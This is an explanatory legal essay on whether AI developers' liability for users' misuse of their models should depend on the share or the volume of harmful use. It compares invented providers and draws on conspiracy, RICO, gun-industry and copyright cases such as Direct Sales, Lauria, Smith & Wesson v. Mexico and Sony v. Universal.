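# Should AI Developers' Misuse Liability Depend on the Share or the Volume of Harmful Use?

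## Share, volume and the kinds of liability they could decide

People sometimes use artificial intelligence (AI) models to defraud, hack or threaten others. Victims and prosecutors can pursue the user, but they may also want to pursue the AI provider, the company that developed the model and offers it to others through its own service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Lawyers use "misuse" to mean deliberately using a model to harm others or break the law. One could measure a provider's connection to misuse by the share of its use that is harmful or by the volume, the absolute amount of harmful use, and these two measures often give opposite answers.

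American politicians disagree about whether providers should be liable for misuse at all. A 2026 White House framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Around the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

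### Two invented providers

Suppose Provider A runs a small service, Provider B runs a very large one, and both keep perfect records for the same month.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| All requests served | 50,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Harmful requests served (volume) | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests as a share of all requests | 30% | 0.01% |

By share, A is 3,000 times worse than B. By volume, B is almost seven times worse than A.

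The share of harmful use is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses in the same period, counted in the same unit. The unit could be requests, conversations or accounts, but it has to be the same above and below the line. The volume of harmful use is the absolute number of harmful uses in a period, whatever the total. Total use connects them:

volume = share × total use

If a provider's total use stays constant, the share and volume of its harmful use rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one a court looks at. The choice matters when comparing providers of different sizes, or one provider before and after it grows. If B doubles its traffic and attracts the same mix of people, its share stays at 0.01% while its volume goes from 100,000 to 200,000.

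Share and volume both depend on who uses a model as well as on what the provider does to stop misuse, so neither measures how good the provider's protections are. The safeguard failure rate does, because it is the proportion of attempted misuse that the protections let through. A's model might be unusually good at computer security and attract many would-be hackers, who attempt 1.5 million harmful requests. If A refuses 99% of them, the remaining 1% are the 15,000 in the table. B might have no protections, so that all 100,000 harmful requests its users attempt succeed. A's failure rate would then be 1% and B's would be 100%, with the shares and volumes exactly as before.

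Severity, or how much harm each harmful use does, can change the ranking again. Total harm is volume multiplied by average severity. If A's harmful requests do on average more than about 6.7 times as much harm as B's, they do more total harm despite their smaller volume.

### What a defendant must have known or done

Liability comes in several kinds, and they differ in what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove.

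Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Its best-known form is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly and culpably giving substantial help to the wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, draws on that ruling to argue that a provider of a general-purpose model would rarely meet this standard. Vicarious liability in copyright law is a form of secondary liability that doesn't require knowledge. A defendant is liable if it profits directly from someone's infringement and fails to use its power to stop it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

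Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take to avoid harming others. A defendant can be negligent without wanting the harm or knowing that it was happening, if the harm was foreseeable and the defendant did too little to prevent it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe a company that releases a model without checking how people might abuse it and without reasonable safeguards. Someone then uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The worm's author is to blame, but courts now tend to excuse the company only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts, however, have shielded gun manufacturers even from suits over clearly foreseeable misuse.

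Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. Courts have traditionally applied this to a few dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Parts of product liability law are also strict, though a plaintiff usually still has to show a defect. The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *AI Product Liability* (2026).

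Criminal liability normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. According to Just Security, someone who helped with another person's crime must have acted with specific intent, meaning the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. When prosecutors charge a company with a crime of its own, recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, can be enough. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford on that basis after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company.

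Regulatory penalties punish a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed, and the company's state of mind often matters little. Courts order damages after an injury, and the victim receives them. Proposals can combine the two. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

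### Evidence, trigger and penalty

Share and volume matter when someone has to prove a case, decide where a duty begins, or work out what a defendant owes, but neither is part of the definition of any of these kinds of liability.

A figure such as a share of sales can be evidence of intent. The US statute on drug paraphernalia lists eight factors that may help decide whether an item is paraphernalia, including the ratio of the item's sales to the business's total sales and the existence and scope of legitimate uses in the community. A shop that sells little besides pipes raises more suspicion about its purpose than a general store does. Just Security expects prosecutors to reason the same way about an AI provider if a substantial portion of its users break the law.

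It is hard to tell how much weight such a ratio carries. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx over its deliveries for illegal online pharmacies, which were a small fraction of its business. It dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell how much the small fraction mattered. Rates can also help prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that when people sue over the design of a car, courts consider the fatality rate of the whole product line, among other things.

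A figure can instead be a trigger, the point at which a duty or liability begins. A legislature might order providers to check their customers' identities once harmful requests pass 1% of the total, or once they pass 50,000 a month. The choice of figure then decides which provider has the duty, because only A passes 1% and only B passes 50,000. A duty can also apply regardless of either figure. Banks, for example, have to monitor transactions however few of their customers launder money.

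A figure can also set the size of a penalty. Suppose the law charged $100 for every harmful request served. B would owe $10 million and A $1.5 million, but averaged over all the requests each company served, B would pay one cent per request and A $30. A flat charge per harmful request therefore makes a company's penalty per request served proportional to its share of harmful use. One objection to using volume as a trigger for liability is that any provider will cross the threshold if it grows enough. That objection is much weaker when volume is used to set the size of the penalty.

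The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* involved all of these roles at once. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider, over its subscribers' illegal music downloads. As evidence of what Cox knew, they used the volume of infringement notices, which was more than 163,000 according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The jury awarded $1 billion. Volume also determined how large that penalty could be. Copyright law allows at most $150,000 per work, even for willful infringement, so the award required at least 6,667 works.

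The Court threw out the verdict because it found no intent, which contributory infringement requires. A plaintiff can show intent only if the company induced the infringement (actively encouraged people to use its service unlawfully) or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some subscribers would infringe was not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Court based this test on its older cases about dual-use technology, which has both lawful and unlawful uses.

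Much of the dispute over share and volume comes from confusing these kinds of liability. If 99.99% of the use of a provider in B's position is harmless, that is good evidence that the provider didn't set out to help criminals. It is weak evidence that the provider was careful about the other 100,000 requests, and it has no bearing on what the company owes the victims. Critics make the same mistake when they treat the 100,000 requests as proof of bad intent.

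Some lawsuits may not depend on either the share or the volume of harmful use. OpenAI faces a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Those arguments concern one user and one crime, and would be the same however many users ChatGPT had.

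### The case for each standard

Share has the advantage of counting a service's harmless uses, which are part of the denominator. Ramakrishnan does not propose a share test, but his argument against strict liability for misuse helps explain why someone might want one. He argues that a general-purpose model does a lot of good that its developer cannot charge for. If the developer has to pay for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit, it will hold back services worth having. His example is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm has good reason to make the model refuse such questions, even though most people who ask would be better off with an answer.

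Volume also depends on how many companies the same traffic is divided among, which seems to have little to do with blame. If B were split into 20,000 companies the size of A, with its users divided evenly among them, each company would serve five harmful requests a month. Each company's volume would then be negligible, though no victim would be any better off.

The argument for volume starts from the harm to victims. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer using B's model is no better off because 999.9 million other requests did no harm. An English court took a similar view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a steam traction engine. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the court said that a dangerous machine is a public mischief if the profit from it "will not pay for the damage".

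Economists have a more exact version of this argument. A careful driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Strict liability makes him weigh the extra risk, because he will pay for any accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has applied this reasoning to advanced AI. A provider that doubles its traffic while the share of harmful use stays constant is in much the same position as the driver. Ramakrishnan thinks the point proves less than Weil supposes, since a court can also find it negligent to release a dangerous model at all.

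There is also a practical argument for volume. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that telling millions of users to be careful does not work. Only the designer can prevent misuse across all of them, so the designer should usually bear the cost, in proportion to how much harm occurs and how often. The essay adds that a user may do far more damage than he could pay for, so the seller of something that dangerous ought to know its customers and in effect insure everyone else against them.

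Defenders of strict liability, such as the economist Steven Shavell, respond to the worry about lost benefits by proposing that the government subsidise those benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a developer does about a particular risky request, because refusing would still spare it a possible lawsuit, however much public money it received. A subsidy would have to reward specific answers in specific circumstances, and he doubts that any legislature could run such a scheme.

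### Questions for a drafter or judge

State legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise legislators to pin down which harm they mean and who is best placed to prevent it. Anyone who wants to build a misuse standard on share or volume has further questions to settle:

1. Does a large share of unlawful customers show that a supplier meant to help them?
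2. Should a technology's lawful uses protect its maker, and how many lawful uses are enough?
3. What can the law reasonably expect of a service with billions of users, where a minute share is still an enormous volume?
4. Is it better to judge a company by its controls or by the harm that gets past them?
5. How would providers change their behaviour under each standard?
6. Can anyone estimate the share of harmful AI use well enough to rely on it, given that every detector makes mistakes?
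7. What counts as one harmful use, and how many trivial ones equal a grave one?
8. What does the law already demand of AI providers?
9. What should the text of a standard say, and how would it treat companies like A and B?

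## Inferring intent from unlawful customers: conspiracy and racketeering law

Anyone who sells goods to criminals, knowing what the goods are for, risks a charge of conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. The agreement can be unspoken, and prosecutors can prove it from conduct. Intent is usually harder to prove, because they must show that the seller meant to help the crime and wasn't just indifferent to it. During Prohibition, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether selling supplies to a known bootlegger was enough to make the seller a conspirator.

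### Sugar, yeast and morphine

In 1937 and 1938 bootleggers set up 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) describes the businesses that supplied them. Joseph Falcone, a wholesaler, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months and sold them to three grocery firms, which sold sugar to the distillers. One of those grocers, Alberico, bought more than half a million pounds in the first three months of 1937, when five or six stills were running. He bought very little after officials raided the stills in April, and his purchases rose again when they restarted in September. Others sold the distillers yeast and five-gallon cans.

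The judges overturned the suppliers' convictions even while assuming that the suppliers knew where their goods were going. In the court's view, a merchant must promote the criminals' venture and "make it his own" to join the crime. Continuing a lawful trade when some buyers misuse what he sells isn't enough.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result on a narrower ground. Prosecutors had charged the suppliers with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists. The Court found the evidence of how much the suppliers had sold to known distillers "too vague and inconclusive" to show that they knew of the conspiracy. It left open whether better evidence about quantities could show this.

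Prosecutors had that evidence in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, or 100 grains of morphine. In the last six months of 1939, the company sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month. That is a rate of 30,000 to 36,000 grains a year, at least 300 times what a normal practice could use. Tate resold the tablets to addicts and dealers for at least twice what he paid.

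That multiple of 300 compares one customer's purchases with what a lawful customer would need. It is neither the share nor the volume of harmful use, since it leaves out the seller's other sales. An AI provider could look for a similar excess in a single account, such as one that asks for 50,000 differently worded messages about an unpaid parcel fee. The comparison would be rougher, because lawful demand for text varies far more than a doctor's need for morphine.

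Direct Sales would have looked fairly innocent if judged by the share of its sales that were illegal. Even if all its narcotics sales had been illegal, they brought in about 15% of its revenue and made up 2.5% of the quantity of goods it sold.

Another percentage in the case looked much worse for Direct Sales, as about 27% of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were its customers, although doctors could choose among more than 1,350 wholesalers. This is the share of known offenders who used the company, which is easily confused with the share of its customers who were offenders. The figure was striking because Direct Sales was small, with annual sales of $300,000 to $350,000. A company that serves most of a market would expect to serve most of the criminals in it too. If half of all scammers who use AI use Provider B, the very large provider in the earlier example, that may only mean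 that half of all AI users do.

The Court relied on much more than quantities. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a supplier, and had told it how little morphine a normal doctor orders. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets, but went on offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at large discounts. When Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form, it sent the 1,000 and wrote to tell him to reorder the rest separately. On a red sticker sent with the letter, it urged him to anticipate future needs and take advantage of the discounts. The justices concluded that the company had encouraged an illegal business and profited from it.

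They also distinguished morphine from sugar. The law restricted who could buy morphine and how, so heavy discounts couldn't create many new lawful customers, as they might for sugar. Large orders and high-pressure selling that would be innocent for ordinary goods could therefore prove that a seller of restricted goods knew about the buyer's crime, and help prove that the seller intended to further it.

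A general-purpose chatbot is closer to sugar, while a model that a company offers only to vetted customers because it is good at breaking into computers is closer to morphine. The restriction gives the seller a reason to ask about a strange order. But Congress imposed the restrictions on morphine, and a company's own rules may carry less weight with a court. Direct Sales also argued that it had done its duty by collecting a signed order form for each sale. The Court answered that this argument would protect even a written agreement to supply an illegal business, as long as the paperwork was in order. The same answer would apply to a provider that pointed to the terms of service its users accept.

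In a footnote to the decision, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a seller who keeps selling to a buyer it knows is breaking the law may still escape a conspiracy charge if it does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

### The answering service

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal used *Falcone* and *Direct Sales* to work out when knowledge is enough to show intent. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service used by three prostitutes whom Los Angeles police were investigating. A policewoman, Stella Weeks, signed up and hinted broadly that she was a prostitute who wanted to hide her work from the police. The office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get".

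When the police arrested Lauria, he complained that a rival called Hollywood Call Board had 60 to 70 prostitutes as customers, while he had only 9 or 10. He kept separate records on the customers he knew or suspected to be prostitutes. He had been a client of one of the three women under investigation, and knew that she paid for 500 calls a month. A grand jury indicted him for conspiracy to commit prostitution, the trial judge dismissed the indictment, and the prosecutors appealed.

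Lauria's admissions settled what he knew. On intent, the judges found no direct evidence that he had encouraged or directed anyone's prostitution, so they turned to the circumstances from which earlier courts had inferred it:

1. The supplier has a financial stake in the crime, for instance because he overcharges criminals. An English court had upheld a conviction where a man let a room to a prostitute from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent. Nobody showed that Lauria charged prostitutes extra.
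2. The goods have no lawful use. The examples included crooked dice sold to casinos and a wire service whose racing news only illegal bookmakers needed. Plenty of lawful customers need an answering service, including nurses and nightclub entertainers who get calls at odd hours.
3. The buyer orders far more than any lawful need could explain, as Tate did.
4. Sales for illegal use make up a high proportion of the seller's total business. The court's example was an English directory of prostitutes, whose business came almost entirely from their advertisements.

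Prosecutors offered no evidence that Lauria did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes. The opinion never gives his total number of customers, so ten prostitutes could have been half of his clientele (if he had 20 customers) or 1% (if he had 1,000). Lauria's complaint about Hollywood Call Board compared the number of prostitutes each firm served, which doesn't show which firm had the higher share.

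*Lauria* is therefore good authority for treating a high share as evidence of intent, but it doesn't specify how high the share must be. The directory is an easy case because nearly all of its business comes from prostitutes. Judge Richard Posner later drew a similar contrast between a dress shop with some prostitutes among its customers and a massage parlour whose owner knows it sells only sex. H2O's *People v. Lauria*, an online casebook, asks students to apply the decision to Facebook, whose marketplace some people use to trade in drugs or guns. It also mentions Silk Road, which dealt largely in them. Silk Road's operator, Ross Ulbricht, was convicted of conspiracy. None of these comparisons shows how a judge should treat Provider A, the small provider with a harmful share of 30%.

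The court cared about proportion because a supplier who depends on criminals for much of his income has acquired what the judges called a "special interest" in their success. On that reasoning, the most useful share to measure is the share of revenue. A has a reason to want harmful use to continue if it brings in 30% of A's revenue. The inference of intent is much weaker if the 30% consists of free requests that cost A money to answer, and A's refusal of 99% of attempted misuse weakens it further.

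The judges treated serious crimes differently. They said an answering service might be guilty on knowledge alone if it continued to serve a customer it knew was using the service to collect ransoms, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money. The same would apply to someone who sold gasoline knowing that the buyer was making Molotov cocktails for terrorism. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, or minor offence, and for misdemeanours they required more than knowledge. They reasoned that people have a stronger duty to distance themselves from grave crimes, and that making everyone police their neighbours' petty offences would do more harm than good.

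For a provider like B, this could matter more than share or volume. Suppose its staff investigate an account, learn that the customer is using the model to extort ransoms from hospitals, and leave the account open. That account might be one in 100 million and add almost nothing to B's share or volume of harmful use, but B's conduct would be close to the court's ransom example. Knowing that 0.01% of all requests are harmful is different, because it doesn't tell B which customers are responsible.

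This part of *Lauria* gives prosecutors only limited support. It comes from a state appeals court in a misdemeanour case, so the remarks on serious crimes weren't needed for the decision. The court declined to say that knowledge is enough for every felony, and it thought the answer especially uncertain for acts that are criminal only because a statute forbids them. The footnote in *Direct Sales* suggests that knowledge is not enough, since it tolerates many knowing sales of a dangerous drug.

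On the same day, the California Court of Appeal also decided a companion case, *People v. Roy*, in which it didn't need to infer intent from quantities. The same policewoman, Weeks, had joined a rival answering service run by Theresa Roy. Roy advised her to check her clients' references and not to get greedy. When Weeks complained that business was slow, Roy put her through to another customer, Kathy Martin, who had more clients than she could handle. Martin discussed sending Weeks some of them for a 60–40 split. The court reinstated the indictment against Roy and Martin. It said that Roy couldn't have been charged if she had only run her switchboard, even though she knew that some of her customers were prostitutes, but that referring clients from one prostitute to another was a separate business with no lawful purpose.

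The presiding judge dissented. He saw no evidence that Roy and Martin had ever agreed on anything. Roy might have conspired with Weeks, but prosecutors hadn't charged that. Neither he nor the majority relied on the number of prostitutes on Roy's switchboard.

The two opinions don't quite agree about advice. In *Lauria* the judges cited Roy's case as one with direct evidence of intent, and gave advice on illegal use as an example of such evidence. In *Roy* they said that her general advice would not have been enough without the introduction. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot, unlike a telephone switchboard, gives its users advice. A model may tell a would-be fraudster how to avoid suspicion, much as Roy told Weeks how to stay out of jail. But Roy knew whom she was advising, whereas usually nobody at an AI provider has read the conversation. Prosecutors would therefore have to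 prove the necessary intent from what the company's people knew and decided.

At the end of *Lauria*, the judges noted that lawmakers had other ways to deal with the problem. A city could license answering services and revoke the licences of those that tolerated prostitution, or a statute could make it a crime to provide the service to prostitutes. A legislature can create a separate duty for suppliers who know about unlawful use but are indifferent to it, instead of broadening conspiracy law to cover them.

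### Hundreds of thousands of guns

Mexico's lawsuit against the American gun industry tested how much the volume of misuse matters to liability. In 2021 Mexico sued seven manufacturers and a wholesaler for $10 billion. The complaint, reprinted in Smith & Wesson's *Appendix* (2024), alleges that smugglers take more than half a million guns a year from the United States into Mexico. The defendants made about 68% of the American guns that Mexican authorities recovered from crimes, so Mexico attributed at least 340,000 smuggled guns a year to them, worth more than $170 million.

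The complaint also offered a higher estimate of 597,000. Researchers had estimated that 2.2% of guns made in the United States end up in Mexico, and the complaint multiplied that by 39,695,315 guns made in 2020. But that figure is the number of background checks the FBI recorded that year, and American manufacturers made only about 11 million guns. The same 2.2% gives roughly 240,000 smuggled guns from all manufacturers, less than half of even Mexico's lower figure for the industry. Anyone who estimates volume by multiplying a share by a total runs the same risk, because an error in the total makes the result wrong by the same proportion.

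Mexico described the volume of the trade, writing of a "torrent of guns". Smith & Wesson's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, gave a share instead, stating that "about 2% or so" of American firearms are smuggled into Mexico each year. It stressed that manufacturers sell to federally licensed wholesalers, who sell to licensed dealers.

A 2005 federal law limited what Mexico could argue by barring most suits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. One exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby causes the harm. Mexico argued that the companies had done this by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales, and a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados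 Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025).

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) excerpts at length, accepts that the manufacturers know that some dealers sell to traffickers, and that the manufacturers could do more to find those dealers and cut them off. But this wasn't enough to make them liable. An ordinary merchant doesn't become liable for his customers' crimes just because he knows that some fraction of them will misuse his goods. He has to promote the crime and make it his own, as the Second Circuit put it in the sugar case 85 years earlier.

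Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer helped with. Someone can aid and abet a whole category of crime, but the Court then expects assistance that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Mexico itself alleged that the companies treated rogue dealers exactly as they treated honest ones. It didn't name the rogue dealers, or give good reason to think the manufacturers could identify them. Failing to supervise dealers was an omission, and omissions seldom count as aiding and abetting without a separate duty to act. Making military-style rifles and guns with Spanish-language designs didn't show intent either, because many law-abiding people buy them.

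Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, where a single doctor's orders had helped to sustain a conviction. The cases differed because the seller in *Direct Sales* had given the doctor, a customer it could identify, discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more. By the same reasoning, Mexico would still have lost if it had proved that twice as many guns were smuggled, unless it also showed that the manufacturers had taken part in the smuggling.

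The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers were careful, because the 2005 statute kept ordinary negligence out of the case. In a negligence suit against an AI provider, evidence that the company knew about widespread misuse and could have reduced it would matter much more.

### What RICO counts

Prosecutors and plaintiffs who can't tie a business to one particular crime sometimes turn to the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970 (RICO). Congress aimed it at organised crime, but its wording also covers ordinary companies. Its most used provision forbids anyone employed by or associated with an enterprise from conducting its affairs through a pattern of racketeering activity. Most violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and people whose business or property suffers from a violation can sue for three times their losses.

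An enterprise can be a company, a union, a government office or a group of people with no legal form. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), a case about a gang of bank thieves, the Supreme Court said that an informal group needs a common purpose, relationships among its members and enough time to pursue that purpose. An enterprise doesn't have to be mostly criminal, or have any criminal aims.

Racketeering activity means any of a long list of crimes, called predicate acts. The list includes murder, extortion, drug dealing, money laundering and wire fraud, which covers most online scams. A pattern requires at least two of these acts, with the last committed within ten years of an earlier one, not counting time spent in prison.

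Read literally, that could turn any two crimes in a decade into racketeering. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the Supreme Court held that two acts are necessary but may not be sufficient. A plaintiff must also show that the acts are related and that they amount to, or threaten, continuing criminal activity. Customers of a telephone company had alleged that for about six years it bribed members of the Minnesota commission that set its rates, with cash, meals, sports tickets and talk of future jobs. The lower courts dismissed the suit because all the bribes belonged to one scheme, but the Supreme Court revived it.

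Acts are related if they have similar purposes, results, participants, victims or methods, or some other distinguishing connection. Continuity can come from a series of related acts over a substantial period, which must be longer than a few weeks or months, or from the threat of repetition. The Court's example of such a threat was a thug who sells shopkeepers "insurance" against broken windows and promises to return every month for the premium. A legitimate company can also meet the test if the predicate acts are a regular way of doing its business.

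None of these rules depends on what share of a defendant's business is criminal. Northwestern Bell's customers didn't have to show that the alleged bribes made up any particular fraction of its activity, though the company completed an enormous number of legitimate telephone calls during the same years. In that respect RICO is closer to a volume test than a share test, but it requires very little volume. A few connected crimes spread over several years may be enough to form a pattern, even though a hundred unrelated ones may not be.

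In a separate opinion in *H.J. Inc.*, Antonin Scalia and three other justices objected that the "continuity plus relationship" test gave lower courts little guidance about what Congress meant, and suggested that the statute might be unconstitutionally vague. A standard for AI misuse that copied RICO's pattern requirement would have the same uncertainty.

### Could RICO reach an AI provider?

Suppose a ring of fraudsters uses B's model to write thousands of scam messages over three years. The ring could easily qualify as an enterprise engaged in a pattern of wire fraud. Its members would be liable, but B would not automatically be liable for their crimes.

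The chief obstacle is *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993). The accounting firm Arthur Young, which later became part of Ernst & Young, had audited a farmers' cooperative and valued its fuel plant in a way that hid the cooperative's insolvency. Investors sued after the cooperative went bankrupt. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is liable under this provision only for taking part in the operation or management of the enterprise, which the accountants had not done. Providing a useful or even important service to the enterprise isn't enough. Outsiders can still be liable, for example if they use bribes to control an enterprise, and so can junior members who carry out their managers' orders.

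B gives the fraud ring a tool, and the ring decides whom to cheat. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, complicate this slightly, because B's software could do much of the daily work of selecting victims, writing to them and collecting the money. But the ring still gives the orders and nobody at B has any part in running the fraud, so I would not expect a court to treat B as a manager.

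A plaintiff could instead define the enterprise as B together with all its criminal users. *Boyle* makes that difficult, because the users mostly don't know each other and share no purpose with B. Treating B itself as the enterprise avoids that problem, but courts require the defendant and the enterprise to be distinct. The plaintiff would therefore have to sue B's executives and show that they ran the company through a pattern of crimes.

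The defendants would have to have committed those crimes themselves or criminally aided and abetted them. For wire fraud, that means intending the fraud to succeed, so the plaintiff would again need the kind of evidence that convicted Direct Sales, which was evidence of encouragement, special treatment or a stake in the proceeds. RICO also punishes conspiring to violate it, and some appeals courts have held that an outsider can join such a conspiracy without helping to run the enterprise. In those courts, a conspiracy claim avoids the *Reves* requirement, but the outsider must still have agreed to further the scheme.

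Victims who sue under RICO must also show a direct link between the violation and their loss. In *Hemi Group v. City of New York* (2010), the city accused an online cigarette seller of failing to report its customers to the state, which made it harder for the city to collect the taxes those customers owed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the customers' failure to pay directly caused the loss. Smith & Wesson's lawyers relied on this line of cases when they counted eight steps between the sale of a gun and Mexico's costs, though the Court decided that case on other grounds. A claim that B failed to report or block fraudsters would face the same problem.

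RICO also doesn't compensate people for physical injury or grief as such. But in *Medical Marijuana v. Horn* (2025), the Court allowed a truck driver to seek damages for losing his job after a hemp product allegedly caused him to fail a drug test. Someone injured by an AI model's user might therefore be able to claim some financial losses, if the other requirements were met.

RICO fits better where the seller works with the criminals. WormGPT, a chatbot, was advertised on hacker forums in 2023 as a tool for writing fraudulent emails. If the operator of such a service also helped a gang choose targets and took a cut of the money, prosecutors could argue that he was helping to run a criminal enterprise, however few customers he had.

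Elon Musk's 2024 federal suit against OpenAI included racketeering claims, which alleged that the company's leaders had defrauded him into supporting it. The predicate acts he described were therefore the defendants' own, not misuse by the public.

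## Testing a technology by its lawful uses: the copyright cases

The judges in *Lauria* had no figure for the proportion of unlawful customers, but judges in copyright cases have had percentages to consider. They have disagreed about how much lawful use a copying technology needs to protect its maker from liability when customers infringe copyright by copying other people's work without permission or a legal excuse.

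### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners were taping the studios' films and shows from television. Sony had no contact with the owners after the sale, so the studios had to argue that it was liable simply for selling a product it knew some people would use to infringe copyright.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), which Justia reprints, the U.S. Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The majority also said those uses had to be "commercially significant", but declined to say how much use that required. The Court took the rule from patent law, which stops patent owners from controlling the sale of ordinary goods that some buyers use to infringe. The plaintiffs, Universal and Disney, owned well under 10%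 of television programming, and a victory would have given them power over video recorders that people also used to tape everyone else's programs.

The majority gave two reasons why the Betamax passed the test. One was that some copyright owners didn't mind home taping. Officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection, as did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. A survey suggested that about 9% of all recordings were of the kinds of programme these witnesses represented, a figure Breyer (2005) relies on heavily in a later opinion, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*

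The other reason was that taping a programme to watch it later, known as time-shifting, was fair use, which needs no permission. Most owners used the machine mainly for this, so the lawful share of recordings was much higher than 9%. The decision therefore doesn't prove that 9% would have been enough on its own. Justice Stephen Breyer thinks it does, because the majority treated the authorised recordings as a sufficient reason to rule for Sony and fair use as further support.

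In one passage the majority relied on the volume of lawful use. If "millions of owners" tape sports, religious services and *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, it said, the law shouldn't stifle the business just because other owners infringe. This argument has the same weakness as a limit on the volume of harmful use, except that it favours large companies. Any product that sells well enough will have millions of lawful uses, even if they are a tiny share of the total.

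Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, proposed a test based on share. He would have protected the maker if a significant portion of the product's use was lawful, and allowed liability if virtually all of it infringed. He reasoned that nobody would buy such an infringing product for its lawful uses alone, so its maker must be profiting from infringement on purpose. The trial judge had declined to work out what percentage of home recording was legal, and Blackmun wanted to send the case back for an answer. He also thought the word "capable" made the majority's test far too easy to pass, since almost any manufacturer could think of some lawful use.

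Blackmun accused the majority of confusing liability with the remedy. The majority worried about people who used the Betamax lawfully, but he argued that holding Sony liable would hurt those people only if a court also banned the machine. A judge could instead order Sony to pay royalties and let the sales continue.

The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, before Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. People later used them mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, which created an enormous new market for the film industry. A court that judged the machine by its uses in 1978 would have missed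 this later use, which is the best argument for counting uses that a technology is likely to acquire.

### Napster, Aimster and the burden of proof

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. It kept a central index of the available songs but did not store the songs themselves. Up to 87% of the files available may have been copyrighted, according to the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The volume was also growing quickly. The company's own documents predicted 75 million users by the end of 2000, according to the Northern District of California's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000).

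As Ochoa explains, the appeals court made contributory liability depend on whether Napster learned of specific infringing files and failed to act. The court didn't set a limit on the share or the volume of infringing use. Napster could block files through its index, and it shut down when it couldn't comply with the court's order to do so.

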